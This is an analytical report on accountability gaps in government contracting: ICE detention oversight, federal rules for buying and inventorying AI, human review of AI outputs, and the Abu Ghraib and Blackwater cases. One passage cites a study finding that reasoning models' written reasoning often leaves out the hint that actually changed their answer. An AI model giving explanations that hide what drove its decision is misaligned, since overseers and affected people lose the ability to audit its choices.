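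ICE often granted waivers instead, which excused facilities from standards they had failed to meet. Officials approved 65 of the 68 requests that the inspector general examined, and 62 of those waivers had no end date. One allowed a facility to use CS gas, which, according to the request, is ten times more toxic than the pepper spray that the standards permit. Another allowed a facility to house people with serious criminal records alongside people who had only broken immigration law. The officials who approved waivers could not document their authority to do so. Only contracting officers may change a contract, and most of them did not know about the waivers.

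The inspector general blamed missing contract documents and the way ICE managed its contract monitors. Only 28 of the 106 contracts contained a quality assurance surveillance plan, which explains how to report a failure and recommend a penalty. Monitors disagreed about what they could do without one. Of 11 interviewed, five thought they could still file a formal report, two thought they could not, two thought they could report a failure but not seek a penalty, and two did not know. The monitors also worked under the field offices that ran local detention. Two said they hesitated to report failures because they feared retaliation from field office managers, and three field offices restricted monitors' visits to facilities.

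Missing plans cannot fully explain why ICE penalised contractors so rarely. The inspector general counted both companies and local governments as contractors, and nearly all the contracts without a plan covered local jails that held ICE detainees alongside other inmates. All eight facilities that private companies owned and ran under direct contract with ICE had a plan. ICE therefore had clear instructions for penalising those companies, but it penalised them at most twice.

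ICE accepted all five of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to protect the monitors from interference. But in 2021 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that monitors in eight of 12 field offices still had concerns. Some said supervisors limited their use of enforcement tools. GAO concluded that monitors who answered to field offices lacked the independence to oversee the contracts effectively.

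### When the agency cannot replace the supplier

A shortage of alternative suppliers is a plausible reason for field managers to discourage penalties, though the inspector general did not list it among the causes. ICE owned only five of the 211 facilities it used at the end of fiscal year 2017, and those five held about 9 percent of its detainees. If ICE had ended the contract for a large private facility, it would have had to find beds elsewhere for everyone inside, and the owner would have known that. A threat to terminate works only if the company believes the agency can carry it out. A company that expects to keep its contract can treat an occasional deduction as a business expense.

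ICE's contracts often make leaving even harder by guaranteeing payment for a set number of beds, whether or not ICE fills them. While the guarantee lasts, moving detainees out of a bad facility saves little money. In the same 2021 audit, GAO recommended that ICE plan its use of these guarantees more strategically.

Even when an agency does change companies, it may get many of the same staff, as happened when Blackwater lost its contract in Iraq.

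Changing software vendors can be hard even though there is no building to empty, because the old vendor's system may hold years of case files and other programs may rely on it. A general-purpose language model is probably easier to replace than a platform like Palantir's, since several companies sell close substitutes for the model, while DHS has treated Palantir's platform as having no rival. An agency that buys the model and the platform from one vendor loses much of that advantage.

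### Buying AI under US rules

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-22, which guides federal agencies in buying AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) summarises its main requirements. Contracts should settle who owns data and intellectual property, protect privacy and prevent "vendor lock-in" (dependence on one supplier). Agencies should seek proposals that let them move their data and models elsewhere. They should test systems before signing and keep testing them afterwards, using data that the vendor cannot see. Agencies buying "high-impact" AI should tell vendors early what documentation they will require.

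The memorandum also encourages agencies to use quality assurance surveillance plans, which most ICE detention contracts lacked. Such a plan may work better for software than for guards, because an agency can easily count a program's mistakes and deduct money for each one. For example, ICE could deduct a fixed sum for every wrong address a contractor supplies under its skip-tracing contracts, which now pay a bonus for speed. But the agency has to define an acceptable error rate before it signs the contract.

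GAO found that agencies often struggled with this step. It examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, covering 44 contracts and agreements. The sample was not representative and included no ICE purchases, but it included Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system. Officials told GAO that the Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted the technology quickly. They then found they could not hold vendors to the weekly work they needed, and they now set performance measures before awarding follow-on contracts. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought an AI planning tool through an existing contract to save time, and could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award.

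An agency has more bargaining power before it commits to a supplier. Proposals to the Army for targeting software on a new infantry vehicle included licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million annually in total. Because the Army did not yet depend on the software, it was able to reject them and look for a cheaper arrangement.

GAO mainly criticized all four agencies for not systematically recording what they had learned from buying AI, although OMB had told agencies to share such knowledge. If one office discovers a useful penalty clause, other offices may therefore not learn of it. All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to collect these lessons, and DHS planned to revise its guidance by July 2026.

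Some of the largest purchases fall outside the usual contract rules. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies, using a type of agreement that is generally exempt from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). The Government Accountability Office (GAO) had earlier warned that such agreements risk reducing accountability and transparency.

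### A standard clause for language models

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies can buy through. In 2026 it wrote a standard clause for purchases of large language models, the technology behind chatbots and most AI agents. According to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*, GSA published drafts in March and June and announced the final version on 28 September, and the clause took effect on 19 October. The clause is a class deviation, so GSA can use it before formal rule-making.

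*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final version lets the government run its own automated tests of a model and suspend its use at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed the problem. Vendors have seven days to report a material change that significantly weakens a model's safeguards or makes it less accurate. If the government ends a contract because the vendor broke its terms, the vendor may have to pay for removing the system, up to 25 percent of the value of the affected order. The contractor must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley.

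These powers are hard to use for the same reason that detention contracts are hard to terminate. An agency that uses an AI agent to assign its daily cases must stop or reorganise that work to suspend the agent, and it will be reluctant to do so over a modest rise in errors. The March draft tried to make it easier to leave a vendor. It required that agencies be able to export their data in common formats and that vendors offer up to 30 days' access to a replacement model before withdrawing the old one (Eyre, Barbee-Garrett and colleagues, 2026, *AI for Government*).

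The June draft kept the government's ownership of what its staff enter into a model and what the model produces, and barred vendors from training on that material. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) notes that the draft also kept vendors' duty to report incidents to the contracting officer and the federal cybersecurity agency within 72 hours, with daily updates afterwards. Vendors would have to preserve logs for 90 days.

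Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) describes the vendor's duty to report incidents as covering those that affect the handling of government data. A vendor would have to report that an AI agent had leaked a list of people ICE was looking for, but apparently not that it had sent officers to the wrong family's house, if the data stayed secure. The clause mainly protects the government as a customer and gives the family no role.

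In its first draft of the terms and conditions, published in March, GSA also tried to stop vendors from limiting what the government did with their models. Under that draft, an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a vendor's discretionary policies, and the government would have received a licence to use the system for any lawful purpose. GSA removed both provisions in June and limited the licence to the work described in the contract. According to Wiley's alert, the final clause still overrides conflicting company policies and terms of service. A vendor that wants to forbid a particular use would therefore be safer negotiating the limit into the contract than relying on its published rules.

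### What contractors objected to

Contractors' most serious objection was that the clause made them responsible for models they did not build. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argued in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that most contractors do not control the underlying model and cannot guarantee how it behaves. Pullin and colleagues noted that a model's developer might have no contract with the government and might not know that a federal agency was using its product.

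The Professional Services Council, a trade body for government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but said the duties that contractors would have to pass on to developers of open-weight models were unworkable (PSC, 2026). Anyone can download and run such a model, so its developer may have no dealings with the contractor. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the June draft's treatment of open-source AI and to its "unbiased AI principles", which banned ideological judgements in a model's answers.

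GSA conceded several of these points. It removed most of the language on ideology, and contractors now have to pass the clause on only to subcontractors that handle government data. This is fair to a reseller that cannot retrain a model, but it also means the developer may owe the government nothing for a fault that only the developer could fix.

A more important change for coercive work is that the final clause applies only when the government itself is buying AI, and it generally exempts tools that contractors use internally. Pullin and colleagues had thought the June draft might cover a contractor that used a language model to prepare its work for an agency. Under the final version, a skip-tracing company could put ICE's case files into an AI agent and send back an address, and the clause would apparently not apply unless the contracting officer had specified otherwise. The clause also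 does not cover face-recognition software that does not use a language model.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

GSA published its March draft soon after a public break between the government and Anthropic. The company had sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. It insisted on use for "all lawful purposes", according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). It then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that may endanger the systems they serve.

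The government could not replace Claude immediately. American forces reportedly used it in the Iran campaign. The Pentagon gave itself until October to move its classified work off Claude, even though it considered Claude's supplier a security risk and had agreements with other AI companies.

Anthropic challenged the designations in court. In August a federal court in California ruled that one of them was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks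 the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

The majority's reasoning could apply to many companies besides Anthropic. Any vendor that updates a model or runs it on its own computers can influence the model's behavior. If that ability is enough to make a supplier a risk, the government could exclude almost any AI company, and it would have the most reason to exclude those that had raised objections. This could discourage other vendors from asking for limits.

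### Who should set the limits

One argument for private limits is that a contract can forbid a lawful use of AI before Congress does. The purchases from data brokers that Michaels described are largely lawful, so a promise to use AI only for lawful purposes would still allow an agent to search all of that data and build a file on every American. Private limits might also partly replace the check once provided by employees who could refuse an order. If an agent does their work, the vendor may be one of the few parties still able to refuse.

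The opposing argument is that decisions about weapons and surveillance belong to elected officials, because they have intelligence that a vendor lacks and can be voted out, while an AI company's board cannot. A vendor may also set its limits to suit its investors or its reputation, and may change them without consulting anyone. It would be alarming if a company could disable a weapon during a battle because it disagreed with the war.

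This argument is strong against a vendor that changes or switches off a model after the sale, but much weaker against a limit that the vendor discloses in advance and the government accepts in a contract. The government can refuse the terms and buy from another vendor, and a company can decline to sell. The Pentagon could have ended its business with Anthropic over the terms alone. It went further by designating the company a security risk, which penalized Anthropic for refusing.

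The argument that elected government should set the limits supports Congress more clearly than it supports the Pentagon. A department that insists on a contract that allows "all lawful purposes" is asking to be the first judge of what the law allows, often in secret. If Congress banned mass surveillance with AI, the law would bind every agency and vendor, and nobody would need to rely on companies to refuse. Until then, a disclosed contractual limit seems a reasonable stopgap.

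A contract term limiting how an agency uses a model would be an unreliable safeguard. The vendor may waive it to avoid losing a large contract. The vendor may also not be able to see how the agency uses the model on a classified network, so it might never learn of a breach. Even if a breach came to light, the people under surveillance would usually have no right to enforce the contract, because they aren't parties to it.

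## Supervision by officials and the records it needs

An agency can set a standard in a contract, but it learns whether the company meets that standard only if somebody watches the work. Governments assign officials to supervise contractors, and they often respond to worries about AI by promising that a human will check the output. A supervisor needs to see the work and have the authority to stop it. Anyone who later judges the supervision needs a record of what happened.

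### Hired interrogators at Abu Ghraib

In 2003 the US Army was short of interrogators in Iraq, so it hired some from the company CACI to question detainees at Abu Ghraib prison. It bought their services through an existing information technology contract, which an Interior Department office in Arizona administered. After photographs of soldiers abusing prisoners came to light, Major General George Fay investigated the military intelligence brigade that ran interrogations there. His report appeared in August 2004.

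The contractors formally had two sets of supervisors. Military intelligence officers directed their daily work, and a contracting officer's representative was supposed to check that CACI delivered what the contract required. Fay found that this representative did not work at the prison and that nobody credibly oversaw the contract there. The officers on site had no training in managing contractors, and no Army doctrine explained how to direct or discipline them. The Army's inspector general separately found that 11 of 31 contract interrogators in Iraq had no formal training in military interrogation.

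Some witnesses thought the contractors were supervising the soldiers. *Bad to Worse* (Government Executive, 2004) reports that a sergeant told the inquiry that CACI employees seemed to be in charge of government personnel, and that an organisation chart showed a contractor heading detainee screening with soldiers as subordinates. CACI's chief executive, Jack London, replied that its staff always worked under military command and might have looked like leaders only because they worked alongside soldiers. Even if London was right, soldiers who believed that a contractor outranked them were unlikely to challenge the contractor's actions.

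The Army had to reconstruct much of what happened from more than 170 interviews and 9,000 documents. Investigators identified 27 people, including four contractors, who were allegedly involved in abuse, and another eight, including two contractors, who allegedly failed to report it. The CIA had also held some detainees at the prison without entering them in the prison's records. The most important evidence was the guards' photographs, which a soldier gave to Army investigators in January 2004. No supervisor had asked for them, and without them the abuse might have stayed hidden for much longer.

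### Records that companies keep

Outsiders usually have less access to a private prison's records than to a public one's. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency, but it does not apply directly to the agency's contractors. Outsiders may therefore be unable to get a company's staff rotas, incident reports and video unless the agency has copies or controls the originals. FOIA also covers records that a contractor stores on an agency's behalf, but a company can argue that it keeps a record for its own purposes.

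Even when the agency has a copy, FOIA exempts confidential commercial information from disclosure. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court broadened that exemption, ruling that information can qualify even if its release would not cause substantial competitive harm. The case concerned grocery stores, but the rule also applies to prison companies and software vendors.

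People who sue for contractors' records sometimes win. In 2016 a federal judge in New York ordered ICE to release prices and staffing plans from its detention contracts. The government accepted the ruling, but two prison companies, GEO Group and Corrections Corporation of America, tried unsuccessfully to overturn it. In Tennessee, a state appeals court held in 2009 that Corrections Corporation of America was the functional equivalent of a public agency and had to open many of its records. Members of Congress have repeatedly tried, without success, to extend FOIA to private prisons that hold federal inmates. People who want these records may therefore have to pay for a lawsuit before they can learn whether the records show anything wrong.

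### What the White House requires for AI

Federal agencies must publish some information about their AI without waiting for a request. The main rules are in OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), also known as memorandum M-25-21, which is a companion to the purchasing memorandum M-25-22. Most agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year and apply extra safeguards to any "high-impact" use.

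OMB classes AI as high-impact when an agency relies on its output as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that have legal or other substantial consequences for people's rights or safety. The wording allows a decision to have more than one principal basis. OMB presumes that certain uses meet the test, including identifying criminal suspects, tracking people's locations, and assessing the risk posed by foreign nationals who want to enter or stay in the country.

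An agency with a high-impact use must test the system before deployment and write an assessment of its purpose, data and likely effect on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. People affected by the decisions must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", and users and the public must be able to give feedback. The signature is especially useful for accountability because it identifies one official who must answer for the decision to use the system.

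An agency can avoid some or all of these duties in three ways.

| Exemption | What the agency must show | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|
| Determination that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact | The output is not a principal basis for a significant decision | The agency's chief AI officer; OMB on request; the public, in a summary |
| Waiver of one or more safeguards | The safeguard would increase overall risks or unacceptably impede critical operations | OMB, within 30 days; the public, in a summary |
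| Pilot programme | The trial is limited in scale and duration, and people can opt out where possible | The chief AI officer, who must certify and track it |

The chief AI officer is a senior official of the agency that wants to use the system. The officer can overrule a determination and must renew each waiver every year, but neither decision needs approval from an outside body. Agencies similarly certify their own contracts under the rule on inherently governmental functions.

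Some coercive systems fall outside the safeguards. The memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems, which probably excludes military targeting software such as Maven. Intelligence agencies do not have to follow the high-impact rules. The memorandum's definition of AI also excludes programs that only follow rules written by people, so a conventional speed camera would not count, even if it issued many fines.

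### The DHS inventory

In January 2026, DHS published an inventory of 238 AI uses. Hendrix (2026), in *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*, counted 55 that DHS called high-impact and 134 that it called not high-impact. OMB's rules presumed the other 49 to be high-impact, but DHS determined that they were not. DHS therefore exempted nearly half of the 104 uses that were either called or presumed high-impact. ICE's AI uses had nearly doubled in a year to 51, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

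The exempted group includes ELITE, which helps ICE officers find people to arrest. DHS argues that ELITE's AI outputs are "limited to normalized address data", meaning addresses in a standard format, and that officers validate them before acting. The memorandum gives the first argument some support, because it applies only to the functions of a system that rely on AI. The second argument is weaker, because OMB says a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees it.

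Evidence of how officers use ELITE also counts against the exemption. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) cites internal ICE materials showing that ELITE gives each address a confidence score, and sworn testimony indicating that officers used it to find "target rich" areas. If an address extracted by AI puts someone on ELITE's map, that address could reasonably count as a principal basis for sending officers there. The public still has no figures on the software's accuracy and no description of how officers must check its results.

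DHS applies similar reasoning to its border surveillance towers, which are decision aids that detect people in camera footage and alert agents. DHS says the AI "merely alerts", but Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, points out that agents cannot watch the whole border and depend on the alerts to decide where to go. An agent who looks at the camera image can easily tell a person from a cow, so human review may work well for that part of the decision. It doesn't help with people or places the software never flags.

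Agencies have sometimes used systems classed as high-impact before the safeguards were ready. ICE began using Mobile Fortify, its face-recognition app, in May 2025. In January 2026 the app still lacked a finished impact assessment, a fail-safe and an appeal process, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document all the safeguards for their high-impact systems or safely stop using them. DHS missed that deadline and did not post an updated inventory until July.

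The update filled in most of the missing entries but raised doubts about others, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Customs and Border Protection, a DHS agency, had stopped classifying an identity-checking tool as high-impact without giving a reason, and had deleted the risk information it previously published. ICE moved a licence-plate reader back to pilot status, which can exempt it from the safeguards, although the tool had been operating since September 2025. The update also showed that ICE had been using a translation tool for about a year, including in immigration interviews, though the January version had listed it as not yet deployed.

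Not every change reduced scrutiny. DHS upgraded one airport-screening tool to high-impact, though it said an appeal process was "not applicable". ICE also retired the Hurricane Score, a decision aid that rated how likely immigrants were to abscond while their cases were pending. An analysis published by Lawfare describes a feedback loop in which closer monitoring raised a person's score, which could then justify still closer monitoring. ICE had used the tool since 2019 and did not say publicly why it stopped.

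Criticism intensified in October, when Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) concluded in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal standards for transparency. In February, GAO had found that the inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). The two assessments are partly compatible, because an agency can complete every field without telling the public much. In the updated entry for Mobile Fortify, for example, ICE says it has established "sufficient monitoring protocols" but gives no results.

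DHS also gave itself more room to depart from its own rules. According to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026), a directive that took effect in September lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including a ban on improper large-scale surveillance. A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy. But Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, told Wilkinson that it needs no independent review or public notice and never expires. OMB's stricter conditions apply only to waivers of OMB's own safeguards, so they don't cover the surveillance ban, which is a DHS rule. Also in September, ICE awarded a $125 million contract to a Thomson Reuters subsidiary for services that would enable ICE to monitor a million people. DHS had been developing the surveillance system since at least 2020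 with CACI, the company that supplied interrogators to Abu Ghraib. CACI's role became public because Democracy Forward, a legal group, obtained documents through a records request.

### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

DHS's case for exempting ELITE relies on officers noticing when the software is wrong. Froude argues that this reliance is a fallacy because people cannot disregard an AI's output and judge the matter afresh. Experiments support the narrower conclusion that reviewers catch some errors, but often far fewer than a safeguard requires.

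*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested a task close to the one that Mobile Fortify creates. Participants saw a passport photograph and a list of similar faces that software had picked from a database, and had to decide whether any showed the same person. They made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, but specialist facial examiners did about 20 percentage points better than either group.

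Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced rated about 80 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 20 percent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent. The radiologists had specialist training and could examine the original image, whereas an immigration officer may see only the software's summary of a record.

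Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, and gave participants identical advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert. This is evidence against the idea that officials defer more to software than to people, but it does not show that they can recognise bad advice from either source.

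Human review may also fail to remove bias. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. None of these experiments involved immigration officers or AI agents. A real arrest might make an officer more careful, but pressure from a supervisor to finish faster, which experiments usually lack, might have the opposite effect.

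The volume of cases makes careful review harder. ICE's skip-tracing programme allows for up to 50,000 names a month. Spending two minutes checking each address would take about 1,670 hours a month, or roughly ten full-time staff. At 20 seconds a name, the reported pace for Lavender, fewer than two people could do it. Ten salaries are a small cost for a programme with contracts potentially worth $1.2 billion, so money alone does not explain weak review.

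In two minutes, a reviewer can compare an address with the record it came from but can't find out whether the family moved last year. If 5 percent of the addresses were wrong and reviewers caught half of the mistakes, they would still approve 1,250 wrong addresses a month under officials' names.

Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control. Accounts of the crash focused on the pilots' errors, although years of flying with automation had given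 them little practice at handling such an emergency by hand.

An official who approves 240 addresses in an eight-hour day could face similar blame. Unlike in an ordinary accountability gap, somebody would answer for the mistake, but that person had little chance of preventing it. Punishing the official may also make the managers who set the pace look less responsible. Blame would be fairer for an officer who had time to examine a birth certificate but ignored it and relied on the app.

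Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that such policies can legitimise flawed systems by promising a check that people cannot provide. He proposes that agencies first show that the oversight works. Agencies could test reviewers by mixing known errors into their cases, as airport security services do when they project images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens. An agency would then know what share of these errors each reviewer missed, and could lower the workload or stop relying on review. OMB's memorandum requires training and assessment for operators but sets no minimum rate for catching errors.

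### Whether software is easier to supervise than guards

Supporters of automation can reply that human supervision performed badly at Abu Ghraib, and that an AI agent could log every search it ran and every instruction it received. Investigators would then not need 170 interviews to establish who gave the orders. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, make a related argument about bias. An investigator can rerun an algorithm with one fact changed, such as a person's race, and see whether the answer changes, but cannot do this with a guard's decision.

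This advantage depends on what the agency saves. A fixed-rule program will give the same result if it receives the same input. A trained decision aid generally will too, provided the agency has kept the exact version and data. An AI agent is harder to replay, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently and the databases it searched may have changed. The log would need to preserve the model version, the instructions, and everything the agent read and did. A log containing only the final address would be little more useful to a supervisor than a guard's brief note at the end of a shift.

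The agency may not hold the log. If a skip-tracing company uses another firm's AI agent, the record may be on that firm's computers, and ICE may receive only a report. Responsibility can also be split within government. EconoTimes reports that ICE uses Mobile Fortify but Customs and Border Protection operates the matching systems, and that ICE states in its inventory entry that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the models. An officer who made a wrongful arrest might have no way to find out why the app matched the wrong face.

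A person seeking the log would face many of the same obstacles as someone seeking private prison records. A vendor can claim commercial confidentiality, and FOIA lets agencies withhold some records that would reveal law-enforcement techniques. The log may also be deleted before anyone asks for it. GSA's June draft of its AI clause would have made vendors keep logs for 90 days, but someone in detention may need longer to find a lawyer and learn that software was involved. The EU's AI Act sets a general minimum of six months for customers that control the logs of high-risk systems.

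DHS's new directive tells the department to publish AI code where it can. Bowman told Wilkinson that this could be a real gain for transparency, but warned that officials might reuse a model for a purpose nobody had reviewed. Published code would help researchers find general flaws, but it would not show what the system did in a particular person's case, because that also depends on the data it received.

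Even a complete log may not contain the real reason for a decision. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an agency might treat that text as an explanation. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and checking whether a model's written reasoning mentioned the hint when it changed the answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 percent. Both models are old, so the percentages may not apply to current agents, but the test shows that a plausible explanation can leave out what changed the answer.

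Guards also give false reasons, but an investigator can question them and compare their accounts with those of colleagues. With software, the investigator can test its behaviour instead of relying on its explanation. If an agent's stated reason for choosing a house was a recent utility bill, the investigator can remove the bill and rerun the case several times. If the agent still chooses the house, the bill was probably not decisive. The test requires the original data and the same version of the model. The agency or its vendor usually controls both, so a detainee's lawyer would probably need a court order to run it.

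## Criminal prosecution of individuals

Prosecutors can often get records that a company or agency refuses to release, because courts enforce their subpoenas and issue search warrants. A conviction can also send someone to prison, unlike the loss of a contract. But a prosecution needs a court with jurisdiction, admissible evidence, and a defendant who had a guilty state of mind. The government must also be willing to bring the case and let the sentence stand. All of these conditions were at issue during the 13 years after the Nisour Square killings.

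### The shooting and the search for a court

On 16 September 2007, a car bomb exploded near a US diplomat in Baghdad, and the Blackwater team, 19 guards in four armoured vehicles, went out to support the evacuation. Its shift leader took it into Nisour Square, a busy traffic circle, to block traffic. According to *United States of America v. Nicholas Abram Slatten* (2017), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, the convoy had been there for two or three minutes when a bullet hit the driver of a white Kia in the forehead. An Iraqi police officer waved at the guards to stop. When the car rolled forward, the guards fired heavily and launched grenades at it, killing the passenger. They then shot people who were running away or looking for cover. One guard radioed that the team was under fire, but others could not find any threat.

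According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Blackwater Employee Sentenced to Life Imprisonment for Murder*, the driver, Ahmed Haithem Ahmed Al Rubia'y, was an aspiring doctor taking his mother to an appointment. Seven of the 19 guards fired their weapons, killing 14 unarmed people, including boys aged 9 and 11, and injuring at least 17 others.

In June 2004, just before it handed over power, the US-led occupation authority in Iraq issued Order 17, which exempted contractors from Iraqi law in matters relating to their contracts. Iraqi courts therefore could not try them in such matters. A contractor's home country could waive the immunity, but Human Rights Watch (2004) knew of no country that had done so.

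The United States therefore had to prosecute the guards itself, and its power to do so was uncertain. Military courts had once tried civilians who accompanied US forces abroad, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in 1957 and 1960, ruling that it denied civilians their constitutional rights. Most federal criminal laws did not apply abroad, so there were then many crimes that no American court could try. In 2000 Congress passed the Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act (MEJA), which lets federal courts try serious crimes by civilians working for the armed forces overseas. At first it covered only the Defense Department's employees and contractors. The Army had hired its Abu Ghraib interrogators through an Interior Department contract, and in 2004 Congress closed that loophole by extending the act to contractors of any federal agency, "to the extent" that their employment "relates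 to supporting the mission of the Department of Defense overseas".

Blackwater's guards worked for the State Department. Their lawyers argued that MEJA applied to them only while they were actively helping the military, and that protecting diplomats was the State Department's job. The D.C. Circuit held that the guards' employment had to support the military's mission, but their particular conduct did not. By 2007 that mission included rebuilding Iraq, which the diplomats were also doing. Blackwater had also taken over escort work from Army platoons, freeing them for other tasks. One of the three judges dissented from part of this reasoning. In *Slough v. United States* (2018), the guards asked the Supreme Court to reject a "virtually boundless" reading of MEJA, but the Court declined to hear the case.

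The reading has limits. The appeals court expressly left open whether MEJA would cover a State Department caterer who assaulted someone while serving meals. MEJA might also not cover a guard at an embassy in a country where the US military has no mission. Jurisdiction is a much smaller obstacle inside the United States, where ordinary federal and state criminal law applies to companies that detain or trace migrants.

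### From dismissal to pardon

Prosecutors had more trouble with evidence than with jurisdiction. Immediately after the shooting, the State Department required the guards to explain what had happened. Prosecutors may not use compelled statements, directly or indirectly, against the people who made them, and some grand jury witnesses had relied on the guards' statements. In 2009 a judge dismissed the whole case for that reason. The appeals court revived it in 2011 and told the judge to examine the effect of the statements on the case against each defendant separately. A new team of prosecutors then took the case to a new grand jury. By then it was too late to charge one guard, Nicholas Slatten, with manslaughter, so they charged him with murder, which has no time limit.

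An agency could damage a case involving an AI agent in the same way if it ordered its staff to explain the agent's mistake. The agent's log would not raise this problem, because the right against self-incrimination protects neither software nor companies.

In October 2014, after seven weeks of deliberation, a jury convicted Slatten of murder. It convicted Paul Slough, Evan Liberty and Dustin Heard of manslaughter, attempted manslaughter and a firearms offence. Slatten received a life sentence and the others 30 years and a day each, almost all of it the mandatory minimum for the firearms offence. The UN's working group on mercenaries said the prosecutions had ended a "cycle of impunity", according to UN News' *Blackwater convictions spotlight need for treaty on private security* (2014).

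In 2017 the appeals court ruled that the 30-year minimum was cruel and unusual punishment in this case. It also overturned Slatten's conviction because he should have been tried separately, so that the jury could hear a co-defendant's statement that he, not Slatten, had fired first. Slatten's next trial ended without a verdict, but the one after that again ended in a murder conviction and a life sentence. The other three received new terms of 151 to 180 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Blackwater Employee RE-Sentenced for Fatal 2007 Shooting at Nisur Square* (2019). A fifth guard, Jeremy Ridgeway, had pleaded guilty in 2008, testified against his colleagues and received a sentence of a year and a day. Neither the shift leader nor any Blackwater manager faced charges over the deaths.

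President Trump pardoned Slatten, Slough, Liberty and Heard on 22 December 2020. PBS's *Trump pardons 15 people, including Republican allies* reported that supporters thought their punishment excessive. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary Regarding Executive Grants of Clemency* (2020) cited the men's military service and noted that the appeals court had found fault with Slatten's first trial. Another jury had since convicted him, however. The statement also said prosecutors had recently disclosed that the lead Iraqi investigator might have had ties to insurgents. This doubt was more serious because the investigator had collected evidence, but the case also relied on testimony from guards in the convoy. The judge who resentenced the other three men had rejected any question about their factual guilt.

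The president did not have to consult the victims, who could not appeal the pardons (U.S. Department of Justice, *Presidential Pardons*). The UN working group, which had welcomed the convictions, called the pardons an "affront to justice" (UN Geneva, *US pardons Blackwater guards*, 2020). Its head argued that the pardons violated US obligations under the Geneva Conventions (*Trump's Blackwater pardons 'an affront to justice'*), though no court has ruled on that. The UN human rights office warned that the pardons could embolden others to commit similar crimes (UN News, *Iraq*).

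### The few other convictions

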